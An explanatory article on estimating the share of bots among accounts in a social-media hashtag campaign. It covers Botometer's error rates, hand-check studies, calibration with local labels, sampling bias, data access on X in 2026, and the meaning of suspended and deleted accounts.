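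The tool wrongly flagged 21 of the campaign's 850 humans, a false positive rate of 2.5 percent. Its sensitivity is 20 percent, so it misses 80 percent of bots. The two errors cancel at a break-even share of 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.80), or about 3 percent bots. In a campaign where 1 percent of accounts are bots, the same tool would flag about 2.6 percent of accounts, more than twice the true share.

The figures of 41 percent and 2.5 percent describe the same 21 people, but only the second belongs in the formula. *Botometer 101*, a tutorial for researchers by Botometer's makers (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), confuses the two kinds of rate. It discusses a threshold above which 10 percent of accounts are human and calls this "a false positive rate of 10%", but that figure is one minus the precision. Someone who entered it as the false positive rate would wrongly conclude that the tool flags at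 least 10 percent of every dataset.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results were worse when the humans in the sample were all German politicians and the bots were all self-described bots. At the same threshold, 0.76, precision fell to 0.24 and sensitivity to 0.1. In a campaign of 1,000 accounts with 150 bots, the tool would flag 15 bots and about 47 humans. That is a false positive rate of 5.6 percent, close to the direct count, in which 27 of the 516 German politicians, or 5.2 percent, scored above the threshold. The break-even share, at which missed bots and wrongly flagged humans cancel out, is close to 6 percent.

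The table shows what the tool would report at other true shares if these error rates stayed constant.

| True bot share | Flagged, all accounts | Flagged, German politicians as the humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 6% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 15% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 7.8% |

In the German case, the flagged share rises by little more than two percentage points as the true share goes from zero to a half. The correction therefore turns a flagged share of 6 percent into a true share of about 9 percent, and 7 percent into about 32 percent. The formula is still correct, but no one could measure its inputs precisely enough to use it.

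Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also tried a more lenient threshold of 0.25 on the automation probability, which another team had used. Sensitivity rose to 0.29 for the full set of accounts, with a precision of 0.55. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 4 percent and a break-even share of between 5 and 6 percent. The tool caught more bots at this threshold, but it also overestimated their share over a wider range of true shares.

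The usual measure of a detector's accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't show whether a count at a particular threshold will be too high or too low. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 for the full set, 0.93 with American politicians as the humans and 0.77 with German ones. Changing the proportion of bots to 15 percent left these figures almost unchanged, because the AUC depends only on how the tool ranks accounts.

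An account's score can also change over time. Over the three months, 27 percent of the self-described bots and 7 percent of the German politicians had scores both above and below 0.76. A study that scores its accounts on a single day may therefore get different error rates than it would a month later.

### What hand checks found

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser started with accounts whose type they already knew. Gallwitz and Kreil instead examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in actual studies. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* describes two such checks, both using accounts taken at regular intervals from a sorted list so that nobody could choose convenient examples.

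In the first check, Gallwitz and Kreil took every 2,500th account from the 270,572 party followers that they had flagged at 0.76. They judged none of the 109 accounts to be bots. More than a fifth had only ever posted one tweet, and many others had been inactive for months or years. For the second check, they took every 1,500th account from the list of flagged accounts that Dunn and colleagues had shared from their study of vaccine tweets. Of these 132 accounts, 11 no longer existed, and Gallwitz and Kreil examined the other 121. Five were automated, including a feed of Dutch research jobs and an account that retweeted posts about green energy. None of the five spread vaccine-critical information. The humans included a paediatric nurse, an economist and two people who had retweeted an appeal for a sick golden retriever.

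Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies by other teams. He et al. (2021) checked 500 randomly chosen users from a debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. Poddar et al. (2021) checked the 68 of 675 accounts that Botometer had flagged in a study of vaccine opinions and found that one was automated.

| Team | Accounts checked by hand | Flagged by Botometer | Bots found |
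|---|---|---|---|
| Gallwitz and Kreil | Party followers | 109 | 0 |
| Gallwitz and Kreil | Accounts tweeting about vaccines | 121 | 5 |
| He and colleagues | Users debating masks | 29 of 500 | 0 |
| Poddar and colleagues | Users with vaccine opinions | 68 | 1 |

These checks give a precision of between 0 and about 4 percent, far below the 59 percent in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test. Even with such low precision, the published counts could be either too high or too low, because Gallwitz and Kreil didn't check the unflagged accounts. If those accounts included more bots than the number of accounts wrongly flagged, the counts would be too low.

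For the party followers, the tool's count was too high however many bots it missed. It flagged 51.8 percent of the accounts and left 48.2 percent unflagged. If the flagged accounts were all human, the true share of bots could not exceed 48.2 percent, even if every unflagged account were a bot. A sample of 109 flagged accounts could by chance contain no bots even if up to about 3 percent of all flagged accounts were bots, but allowing for that raises the maximum only to about 50 percent, still below the 51.8 percent the tool flagged.

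In the vaccine data, Dunn and colleagues flagged 197,971 of 5.1 million accounts, or 3.9 percent. If 5 in every 121 of those were bots, the flagged accounts included about 8,000 bots and 190,000 humans. The published share would be too low only if the tool had missed more than 190,000 bots, or about one in every 26 unflagged accounts. Bots would then be almost as common among unflagged accounts as among flagged ones, so the tool would be barely better than picking accounts at random.

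Gallwitz and Kreil use a similar argument to conclude that the best estimate of the bot share among the party followers is zero. They reason that if Botometer does at least as well as a random number generator, bots cannot be more common among unflagged accounts than among flagged ones. That assumption about Botometer is plausible but not certain. A tool that gives high scores to dormant accounts and low scores to active ones could do worse than chance on bots that post like enthusiastic supporters. Only a check of the unflagged accounts would show whether it does.

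The mask study comes closest to such a check, because it used a random sample of 500 accounts, 471 of them unflagged. It found a false positive rate of 5.8 percent, equal to the whole flagged share, so the corrected bot share is zero. It could not measure sensitivity, because it found no bots in the sample. It also relied on people to recognise bots, which is hardest for the accounts that Botometer is most likely to miss.

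### The reply from Botometer's makers

Botometer's makers object to the way critics have used such checks. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues admit that the tool works poorly with inactive accounts, other languages and new kinds of behaviour. But they accuse some critics of picking small sets of accounts with many false positives to claim that no detector works. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Yang, Menczer and four other researchers address Gallwitz and Kreil by name and make three specific complaints.

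The reply's first criticism is that social media teams often manage the accounts of public figures, on which Gallwitz and Kreil had also run Botometer, so these accounts are poor stand-ins for ordinary users. This is fair, and it also applies to the politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study. It doesn't apply to the samples of 109 and 121, which were drawn from the flagged accounts.

Another objection in the reply is that Gallwitz and Kreil define a bot differently from Botometer, whose definition includes any partly automated account. That definition would count as bots some accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil called human, such as those that repost automatically from another app. Using it could change the results, but probably not by much. Among the 109 party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil describe a local party branch that often cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram, and six people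 who had sent at least one tweet through a mobile game. Counting all seven as bots would raise the precision from zero to about 6 percent. In the vaccine sample, the only accounts with any sign of automation were the five already counted as bots.

Botometer's makers raised the same objection to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study, suggesting that some of the German politicians had automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

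The third complaint, that Gallwitz and Kreil condemned a whole field after examining one detector, Botometer, is correct. Their checks don't show that methods based on coordination or posting times fail in the same way. However, most of the published bot shares they criticise came from Botometer, so their finding about it still matters a great deal for anyone reading those figures.

### Why error rates do not carry over

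Both sides agree that Botometer works much better on some accounts than on others, so a researcher using the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot simply take sensitivity and specificity from an earlier study. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German error rates, measured on politicians and self-described bots, are evidently a poor guide to a party's followers. Entering them in the correction would turn Keller and Klinger's 7.1 and 9.9 percent, found at the same threshold, into 34 and 98 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil's 51.8 percent would become more than 1,000 percent.

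The false positive rate depends on which humans are in the dataset. Botometer tends to flag dormant accounts, and lists of followers include many of them. Every account in a hashtag dataset has posted at least once during the campaign, which excludes many dormant accounts. This helps explain why, at the same threshold, Botometer flagged far more of the party followers than of the accounts tweeting about vaccines.

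Error rates can also vary by occupation. In May 2019, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Botometer misclassified 10.5 percent of accounts related to NASA and 35.9 percent of staff at the German news agency dpa. It also missed 60.7 percent of the bots listed by Botwiki, a directory of openly automated accounts. Combined with that miss rate, the break-even share, at which the two kinds of error cancel out, is about 15 percent for the NASA accounts and 37 percent for the dpa staff. If the true share were between those figures, Botometer could undercount bots in a crowd like the NASA accounts and overcount them in one like the dpa staff.

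Detectors usually perform worse for users than in their published evaluations. The Botometer tutorial reports an AUC of 0.99 for the fourth version. Its developers obtained this figure through cross-validation, repeatedly training the tool on four-fifths of a collection of labelled accounts and testing it on the remaining fifth. In each round, the test accounts were not in the training set, but they came from the same sources.

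A group at MIT showed how misleading a high accuracy score can be. Walsh reports in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems* that the researchers wanted to separate bots from people for a study of harmful information. They downloaded a public dataset, ran a standard program and immediately got 99 percent accuracy. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," said Zachary Schutzman, one of the researchers.

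In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined 11 public datasets that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. They replaced the detectors with decision trees that use at most four yes-or-no questions about an account. On eight of the nine datasets with a published result for comparison, the trees' accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best detector's.

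In one widely used dataset, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98 percent of the accounts correctly. The humans in that dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and they had all tweeted the word. In another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 percent accuracy, five points below the best detector. Collection of that dataset had started from well-known users, and verified accounts were automatically labelled as human. Both rules reflect how the accounts were collected more than how bots behave, and a complex detector trained on the same accounts can learn the same patterns without anyone noticing.

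Hays and colleagues examined how well a classifier handles unfamiliar accounts by training it on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was mostly between 0.75 and 0.78 on accounts from the training datasets, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.57 on the left-out dataset in six of ten cases. The three best results on left-out datasets came from those that shared accounts with the training data or were compiled in similar ways.

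The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. This divisor is 0.14 at a balanced accuracy of 0.57 and 0.04 at 0.52, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would become an error of 7 to 25 points in the corrected share.

The MIT classifiers used only a few basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so Botometer, which uses more than a thousand features, may lose less accuracy than they did. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* also objects that the MIT study tested only supervised detectors, which were already well known to struggle with new data, and that it compared specialised rules with general-purpose tools. The paper adds that some bias in the data is unavoidable, because accounts created by one operator tend to look alike.

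The borrowed error rates are still unreliable. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) report a similar experiment in *Social Bots*, a handbook chapter from the Botometer team, with classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another. Many did poorly, and some had an AUC below 0.5, which means they ranked humans above bots more often than not.

A bot detector can also do well on a new group of accounts because those accounts were added to its training data. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer classified 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4 percent in May 2019. They suspect that its developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, Botometer may not have become more accurate for the people who use a protest hashtag.

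### Calibrating on the campaign itself

Botometer's makers and their critics both recommend labelling accounts from the campaign itself by hand. Yang, Varol and colleagues say the best solution for unfamiliar accounts is to label a batch of bots and humans from the same context and train a new classifier on them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise researchers to keep the existing tool but check a substantial sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts by hand, with separate samples for different languages or topics.

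Suppose a campaign has 100,000 accounts and a tool flags 10,000 of them. The researcher draws 300 flagged and 300 unflagged accounts at random and has people label them without seeing the scores. They find 150 bots among the flagged accounts and 6 among the unflagged ones. Applying these rates to the whole campaign gives 5,000 bots among the 10,000 flagged accounts (50 percent) and 1,800 among the 90,000 unflagged accounts (2 percent). The estimated bot share is 6.8 percent, compared with the 10 percent that the tool flagged.

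The two samples have to be scaled up separately because the researcher deliberately oversampled flagged accounts. Scaled this way, the labels give a sensitivity of about 74 percent and a false positive rate of about 5 percent for the campaign. Pooling all 600 labels would instead give a sensitivity of 96 percent (150 of 156 bots flagged) and a false positive rate of 34 percent (150 of 444 humans flagged), and the Rogan-Gladen correction would then produce a negative bot share.

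Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against this mistake and describe a method that makes fuller use of the scores. The researcher divides the accounts into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and calculates what fraction of each sample are bots. These fractions form a calibration curve, which shows how likely an account with a given score is to be a bot in this dataset. Averaging the probabilities for all the accounts gives the bot share. A single threshold loses information because it treats an account just above it the same as one with the highest possible score.

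A test of the method used simulated datasets of 20,000 items, with up to 2,000 labels each. When the true share was 20 percent, averaging the raw scores gave estimates of 40 percent for a strong classifier and 35 percent for a weak one. After calibration, the estimates were 20.4 and 19.7 percent. The weak classifier's estimate varied more from one sample to the next, but it was right on average. Local labels can therefore make even a poor detector usable, although the resulting interval may be too wide to be informative.

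The estimate is sensitive to the number of bots found among the unflagged accounts. In the example above, each bot the labellers found among the 300 unflagged accounts represents 300 accounts in the campaign. If they had found 3 bots instead of 6, the estimate would have dropped from 6.8 to 5.9 percent.

To create local labels, the researcher must decide what counts as a bot, so the estimate follows the study's definition instead of a mixture of definitions from old training data. Human error still affects the estimate, because the calibrated share leaves out any bot that the labellers mistake for a human.

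Researchers who follow a campaign over several weeks may want to label accounts once and reuse the results. They then have to choose what to assume has stayed the same, and Wu and Resnick show that this choice matters. If they use the Rogan-Gladen correction, they assume that the tool still flags the same fraction of bots and the same fraction of humans. If they reuse the calibration curve, they assume that an account with a given score is still just as likely to be a bot.

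These assumptions conflict whenever the bot share changes. In one simulation, the true share rose from 20 to 60 percent while the score distribution within each group stayed the same. With the weak classifier, a method based on stable error rates estimated 60.5 percent, and one that reused the calibration curve estimated 23.9 percent. In another simulation, the calibration curve stayed the same and the true share was 33 percent, but the method based on stable error rates estimated 98 percent. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption produced errors of 3 to 7 percentage points.

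Stable error rates are the more natural assumption for bots, because whether software runs an account affects how the account behaves, and that behaviour determines its score. If more bots of the same kind join the campaign, the tool should catch the same fraction of them as before. But if a different operator brings in better-disguised bots, or a news event draws in thousands of people who rarely post, both error rates can change suddenly and the researcher needs new labels.

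## Which accounts the data collection can see

Hand-labelling a sample corrects a detector's errors on the accounts in a dataset, but not the bias from accounts that are missing. The way a researcher gathers posts determines which accounts are missing. A 1 percent sample of posts from a campaign with 10 percent bots can show 78 percent bots, even if every account is labelled correctly.

### Four ways to gather posts

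Researchers usually collect posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. A filtered stream delivers posts containing chosen hashtags as users publish them. It captures posts before users can delete them, but it misses the start of the campaign unless the researcher switches it on beforehand.

Twitter's free version of this stream returned at most 1 percent of all tweets at any given moment, according to *When is it Biased?* (2014). Users were posting 500 million tweets a day, so the cap averaged about 58 tweets a second. The stream could include every tweet from a hashtag running at 20 tweets a second, but it would miss about 70 percent of them if the hashtag reached 200 a second. Coverage was therefore lowest when the hashtag was most popular. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013) compared the free stream with the Firehose, Twitter's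 complete and expensive feed, and found that coverage did fall as the number of matching tweets rose.

A random stream delivers a fixed fraction of all new posts. X has a 1 percent stream and a 10 percent stream called the Decahose. X does not filter the Decahose by keyword, so the researcher has to pick out the posts with the hashtag afterwards.

Search retrieves past posts, which suits researchers who hear about a hashtag only once it is in the news. X offers a recent search covering the last seven days and a full-archive search going back to March 2006. Some posts and accounts will have disappeared by the time anyone searches. The archive also attaches current information to old posts. X's *Full-Archive Search metadata timeline* gives the example of a 2010 post returned with the author's current profile description and display name. A detector that relies on the profile would then score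 a different version of the account from the one that took part.

| Route on X | What it returns | Access in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered stream | New posts that match the query | Pay-per-use |
| Random stream | 1 or 10 percent of all new posts | Enterprise contract |
| Recent search | Matching posts from the last 7 days | Pay-per-use |
| Full-archive search | Matching posts since March 2006 | Pay-per-use |

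### Access in 2026

Most of the studies described so far used free data from Twitter. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X then sold two flat-rate plans, at $200 and $5,000, until it switched to charging by use. Duong reported the switch in April 2026 in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*.

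In July 2026 X charged half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile. By late November it had capped pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. Collecting a modest campaign is affordable at these rates, since 500,000 posts by 100,000 accounts would cost $2,500, plus $1,000 for the profiles. In *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*, Yang, Hui and Menczer (2022) used about 60 million tweets they had collected for free in 2018. Collecting the same number of posts would now cost $300,000 and take 20 months under the cap.

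Anyone who needs more has to negotiate an Enterprise contract, which X requires even for the 1 percent stream. *When is it Biased?* proposed using a random stream, which was free at the time, to identify periods when a filtered stream was unrepresentative. Researchers without a contract can no longer run this check.

Researchers studying Europe may have a cheaper option, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to share data with researchers. The threshold is 45 million users in the EU (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The companies covered include Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

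One part of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers researchers' access to public data, such as posts under a hashtag. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the European Commission found X had broken this part of the law through narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a block on scraping (copying data from web pages by program). The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for this and other breaches of the Act. Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine with the American government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

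X has promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to scrape it, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X until January 2027 to carry it out. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient. A researcher starting a study in December 2026 should probably budget for the paid API.

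A second part of the law lets vetted researchers request internal data. This might include login or device records, which would be far better evidence of automation than anything an outsider can see. The route is very new. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Both routes are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, which include effects on elections and civic discourse. Research on a protest hashtag confined to another continent might not qualify.

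### What a hashtag leaves out and lets in

Once researchers have access to the data, they have to turn a campaign into a search query, and a hashtag is the obvious choice. *The Twitter parliamentarian database* warns that a hashtag search can miss people who join a debate without using its hashtags and include people who use the hashtags without joining the debate.

Suppose 10,000 accounts post in support of a protest and 1,000 of them are bots. All the bots use the hashtag, because their operator wants it to trend, but only a third of the 9,000 people do. The dataset then contains 1,000 bots and 3,000 people. The resulting bot share of 25 percent is correct for accounts using the hashtag, but it is two and a half times the 10 percent share among all accounts supporting the protest.

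If protesters use one hashtag in the local language and another in English for foreign readers, a collection based on the English one mostly contains accounts that address foreigners. Opponents may also have their own hashtag. A researcher who leaves it out will miss any bots working against the protest, and may conclude that only one side used bots.

Researchers can reduce these gaps by searching for many hashtags at once. Yang, Hui and Menczer started with well-known ones from the 2018 American midterm elections, such as #maga and #bluewave. They added others that often appeared in the same tweets and removed irrelevant ones by hand, which left 143. The list did not include #ivoted, but the collection still included 40,078 tweets containing it because they also contained a listed hashtag. The collection lacks tweets that used #ivoted without a listed hashtag.

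A list of 143 hashtags no longer fits in one search. X limits a full-archive query on the pay-per-use plan to 1,024 characters, which leaves about seven per hashtag, including the "OR" between hashtags. The researcher would have to split the list and merge the results.

Collecting tweets by hashtag or keyword also captures accounts unrelated to the campaign. In *Real-time Detection of Content Polluters in Partially Observable Twitter Networks*, Nasim, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) studied tweets from 2015 and 2016 about protests in Australian cities. They looked for accounts that kept posting the same link and little else, and found 849 bots that were hijacking the conversation for politics or advertising. The bots wrote about 7 percent of the tweets and made up roughly 2 percent of the accounts, based on a total of about 51,000 users across the city datasets, some of whom may be counted more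 than once. One group of 109 political accounts were all created on the same day in February 2014 and shared only 12 names.

Whether bots unrelated to the campaign belong in the bot share depends on what the estimate is for. An advertising bot that posts under a trending protest hashtag makes the crowd look bigger, but it isn't evidence that anyone faked support for the cause. The data can also include people tweeting about something else, who lower the bot share. The Melbourne data, for example, included people tweeting about Victoria in Britain.

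### Sampling posts instead of accounts

A random sample of posts is neutral for measuring posts, but it over-represents accounts that post often, because each post gives an account another chance to be included.

Suppose each post enters the sample with probability s, independently of the others. An account with k posts stays out only if the sample misses all k of them, which has a probability of (1 − s)^k. The account's chance of getting in, its inclusion probability, is therefore

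π = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If a campaign has 1,000 bots that post 100 times each and 9,000 humans who post twice each, a 1 percent sample of its posts has a 63.4 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including any given bot and a 1.99 percent chance (1 − 0.99^2) of including any given human. The sample should contain about 634 bots and 179 humans, so bots make up 78 percent of the sampled accounts but only 10 percent of the accounts in the campaign.

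| Fraction of posts sampled | Bots in the sample | Humans in the sample | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 1% | 634 | 179 | 78% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,710 | 37% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 6,750 | 13% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

In a very thin sample, almost every account appears only once, and π is close to s × k. The bots' share of sampled accounts then approaches their share of posts, which in this campaign is 100,000 out of 118,000, or 85 percent. A researcher who took that figure as the bots' share of all accounts in the campaign would be mistaken.

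Sampling inflates the bot share only when bots post more than humans. An operator with many accounts can have each one post rarely. If the 1,000 bots posted once each and the humans five times each, bots would make up about 2 percent of the accounts in a 1 percent sample.

*Partisan styles of self-presentation in U.S. Twitter bios* drew one million accounts at random from about six million that had appeared in a 1 percent sample of American tweets in August 2019. The random draw makes the result easy to mistake for a random sample of Twitter accounts, but frequent posters were more likely to be among the six million. The paper acknowledges this and warns against treating the result as a random sample.

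### Correcting for inclusion probability

If the researcher knows each account's inclusion probability, they can undo the distortion by counting each sampled account as 1/π accounts:

estimated bot share = (sum of 1/π over sampled bots) ÷ (sum of 1/π over all sampled accounts)

In the example, each bot counts as 1.58 accounts and each human as 50.25. The 634 bots then represent 1,000 accounts and the 179 humans represent 9,000, which gives the true bot share of 10 percent.

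Calculating π requires k, the number of times the account posted in the whole campaign, which the researcher has to look up separately because it cannot be determined from the sample. Nearly all the sampled humans would appear with a single post, but so would 58 percent of the sampled bots. X sells counts of archived posts that match a query for one cent a request, so checking all 813 sampled accounts would cost about $8 if each needed one request. The counts would not include posts that users have since deleted.

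Large weights also make the estimate unstable. In a campaign of 500 accounts with the same habits, the sample would contain about 32 bots and 9 humans. It could easily contain 6 or 12 humans by chance, which would change the estimated bot share to 14 or 8 percent. Mislabelling a quiet account has a similar effect, since one human wrongly flagged as a bot adds about 50 nonexistent bots to the estimate.

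The formula also assumes a known, constant sampling rate. On the capped stream, the rate fell whenever the hashtag was busy, so (1 − s)^k has to become a product of (1 − s) terms, one for each post, with s set to the rate when it was posted. Weighting cannot correct for accounts that had no chance of being sampled, such as those that never used the hashtag.

It is simpler to collect every post under the hashtag and then draw with equal probability from the list of accounts that posted. *Sampling Twitter users for social science research* notes that random selection requires a sampling frame, a list of the population to draw from. A complete collection provides this list for a hashtag, though nobody has one for a protest.

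### The American voter study

Yang, Hui and Menczer used real data to test how much the sampling method matters. Their collection held 60 million tweets from 3.5 million accounts, posted between 5 October and the end of 2018. They drew two groups of typical accounts from it, one by sampling tweets and one by sampling accounts, and compared them with people who had evidently voted.

| Group | Accounts | How the team chose them |
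|---|---|---|
| ByTweet | 8,092 | At random, with a chance proportional to the account's number of tweets |
| ByAccount | 8,092 | At random, with an equal chance for every account |
| Voter | 8,092 | Posted #ivoted on election day with a picture that showed a real person had voted |
| Voter_auto | 5,920 | Posted #ivoted with a picture in which software found the letters "vot" |
| Ivoted | 8,092 | At random from those who posted #ivoted without a picture |

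To build the Voter group, one researcher spent about 30 hours looking at pictures, most of which showed people wearing "I Voted" stickers. The software took less than 15 minutes and cost about $20. Its picks were right 81 percent of the time, and it found 59 percent of the voters identified by hand.

The two random groups were very different. More than 65 percent of the ByTweet accounts had over 100 political tweets in the collection, compared with at most 12 percent in every other group. The ByTweet accounts tended to have higher bot scores and more often retweeted accounts with high scores. They also leaned conservative, while the ByAccount group was spread fairly evenly across the political spectrum. The Voter group had the lowest bot scores.

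The tweets and the detector were the same for both random groups, so the gap in bot scores comes from how the accounts were drawn. Some of that gap probably reflects enthusiasts rather than bots, because detectors often treat heavy posting as a sign of automation. The Voter group can't be used to tell the two apart, because people who post a selfie with a sticker may be very different from people who post 100 political tweets in three months.

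The groups ranked differently by account losses. On 5 January 2019 the team checked which accounts it could no longer look up because they had been suspended, deleted or made private. The ByAccount group had lost the most, followed closely by ByTweet, while the Voter group had lost very few. Yang and colleagues conclude that Twitter did not treat hyperactivity as a sign of rule-breaking. A sample drawn by account may look less automated than one drawn by tweet and still contain just as many accounts that the platform removes.

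### Keeping only the core

Some researchers collect a whole hashtag and then keep only its most active or best-connected accounts. They may have good reasons, since quiet accounts give a detector little data and network analysis depends on accounts that interact. But the resulting bot share applies only to the accounts they kept. In their Black Lives Matter study, for example, Li and colleagues kept fewer than a tenth of the users collected.

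Requiring a minimum number of posts per account affects the estimate much as sampling posts does. Suppose that in the campaign of 10,000 accounts, 500 of the humans had posted at least ten times instead of twice. Keeping only accounts with ten or more posts would leave all 1,000 bots and those 500 people, so bots would make up 67 percent of the accounts kept.

The effect of keeping only well-connected accounts is harder to predict, because this filter keeps bots that constantly retweet one another but drops bots that get no response. Choosing prominent accounts by judgement also risks biasing the estimate. *Comparing methods for creating a national random sample of twitter users* summarises a comparison of sampling methods in which expert-chosen accounts gave richer and more trustworthy information, but only random samples preserved the statistical properties of the whole.

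Without information about the excluded accounts, a researcher can infer little about them from the core's bot share. If the core is a fraction c of the dataset and has a bot share of p_c, the bot share of the whole dataset lies between c × p_c and c × p_c + (1 − c). The lower bound applies if none of the excluded accounts are bots, and the upper bound applies if all of them are. If the core holds 10 percent of the accounts and half of those are bots, the range is 5 to 95 percent. Scoring a few hundred excluded accounts would narrow it considerably.

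### Limits and filters that hide bots

Data collection can also make the bot share too low, as when a stream is capped and bots post in a burst. Suppose 1,000 bots post once each within ten seconds, a rate of 100 tweets a second, while 9,000 humans post once each at quieter times. If the stream passes only 58 tweets a second, it will catch all the humans but only about 580 of the bots, and the measured bot share will be about 6 percent instead of 10.

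A monthly quota on posts cuts off part of the campaign. A live stream that uses up a quota of 3 million posts halfway through the month misses accounts that join later. Search results start with the newest posts, so a search that runs out of quota misses the start of the campaign, when an operator may have used bots to get the hashtag trending.

Search can also filter out accounts that the platform suspects of spamming. First Draft used Twitter's search API to study the 2017 British election and warned that its results might under-represent such accounts. The Daily Telegraph had reported a network of bots whose usernames consisted of a name and eight digits, but only 2 percent of First Draft's high-frequency accounts fitted that pattern. First Draft suggested that the search filter might partly explain this. Even so, First Draft found more high-frequency posting than an earlier Oxford study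 that had used the stream, so the filter evidently did not determine the result.

Reporters who search in the X app may also miss posts with no likes. *X search stops showing older posts* (2026) describes a user's tests in which the results left out such posts once they were a week old. This would hide bots whose posts get no likes, but also people with few followers, so the bot share among the remaining accounts could rise or fall.

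## What suspended and deleted accounts show

Some accounts in a campaign disappear before anyone scores them. Platforms remove bots, but people also lose or close their accounts, so a missing account is not necessarily a bot. Many bots also stay online for years.

### Looking accounts up again

Rehydration means looking up stored account or post ID numbers to see which still exist. Researchers needed it partly because Twitter's rules let them share the ID numbers of the posts they had collected but not the posts themselves, so anyone who reused a shared dataset had to fetch the posts again.

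The same procedure shows which accounts have gone. For *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University applied it to their stream of tweets about COVID-19 from March and April 2020:

1. They listed the number of every account in the stream, 27 million in all, and drew one million at random.
2. They sent these numbers to Twitter's API in batches. A batch lookup is fast, but it returns only the profiles that still exist and gives no reason for the gaps.
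3. They subtracted the accounts returned from the accounts sent, which left 70,842 missing, or 7.08 percent.
4. They looked up each missing account on its own. This is slower, but the reply shows whether Twitter suspended the account.

Twitter had suspended 9,639 of the missing accounts, or 0.96 percent of the sample. The other 86 percent of the missing accounts were gone for other reasons, most often because their owners had deleted them.

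| What happened to the account | What a single lookup by number returns | Can a detector still score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The profile | Yes |
| Its owner changed the username | The profile, with the new username | Yes |
| Its owner made it private | The profile, marked as protected | Usually not, because outsiders cannot see its posts |
| The platform suspended it | A notice of suspension | Only from stored data |
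| Its owner deleted it | A "not found" notice | Only from stored data |

An account keeps its numeric ID when its owner changes the username. A researcher who saved only usernames will record a renamed account as missing or, if someone else has since taken the old username, may retrieve the wrong account.

"Not found" is harder to interpret than "suspended". Majó-Vázquez et al. (2021), in *The Role of Suspended Accounts in Political Discussion on Social Media*, looked up about eight million accounts that had tweeted about the French, British and German elections of 2017. Of these, 2.47 percent came back as not found, and the researchers could not tell whether the owners or Twitter had removed them. Most of the suspended accounts had been created shortly before the elections, and the creation dates of the not-found accounts followed the same pattern. If their owners had just grown tired of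 Twitter, those dates should have been more spread out.

The result also depends on the day of the lookup. Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*, followed accounts for 30 days and saw some switch between active and suspended. A study should therefore give the date of its lookups. Repeating them would show when accounts disappeared, though X charges for each profile.

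An account's disappearance from a stream of tweets is a poor indicator that X has suspended it. In his study of Botometer's query logs, Elmas took 2,500 accounts that had vanished from a 1 percent stream of tweets and 2,500 that had not. When he looked them up in August 2026, X had suspended 11.0 percent of the first group and 13.3 percent of the second. Many of the accounts that vanished had simply stopped tweeting.

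### Why platforms suspend accounts

Majó-Vázquez et al. list some of the signs of manipulation for which Twitter said it might suspend accounts. They include several accounts with the same internet address or email, automated sign-ups, and floods of tweets that repeat one hashtag. Even these do not always involve software, since one person can open ten accounts from the same laptop and type every post. Other reasons have nothing to do with automation:

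- threats and other violent posts
- racist abuse and harassment
- publishing someone's private information
- impersonating another person
- repeated copyright violations
- returning under a new name after a ban
- being below the minimum age

The lookup does not show which rule the account broke or when the platform suspended it. Twitter also acted on complaints from other users, so one side could raise the number of suspensions among its opponents by organising supporters to report them.

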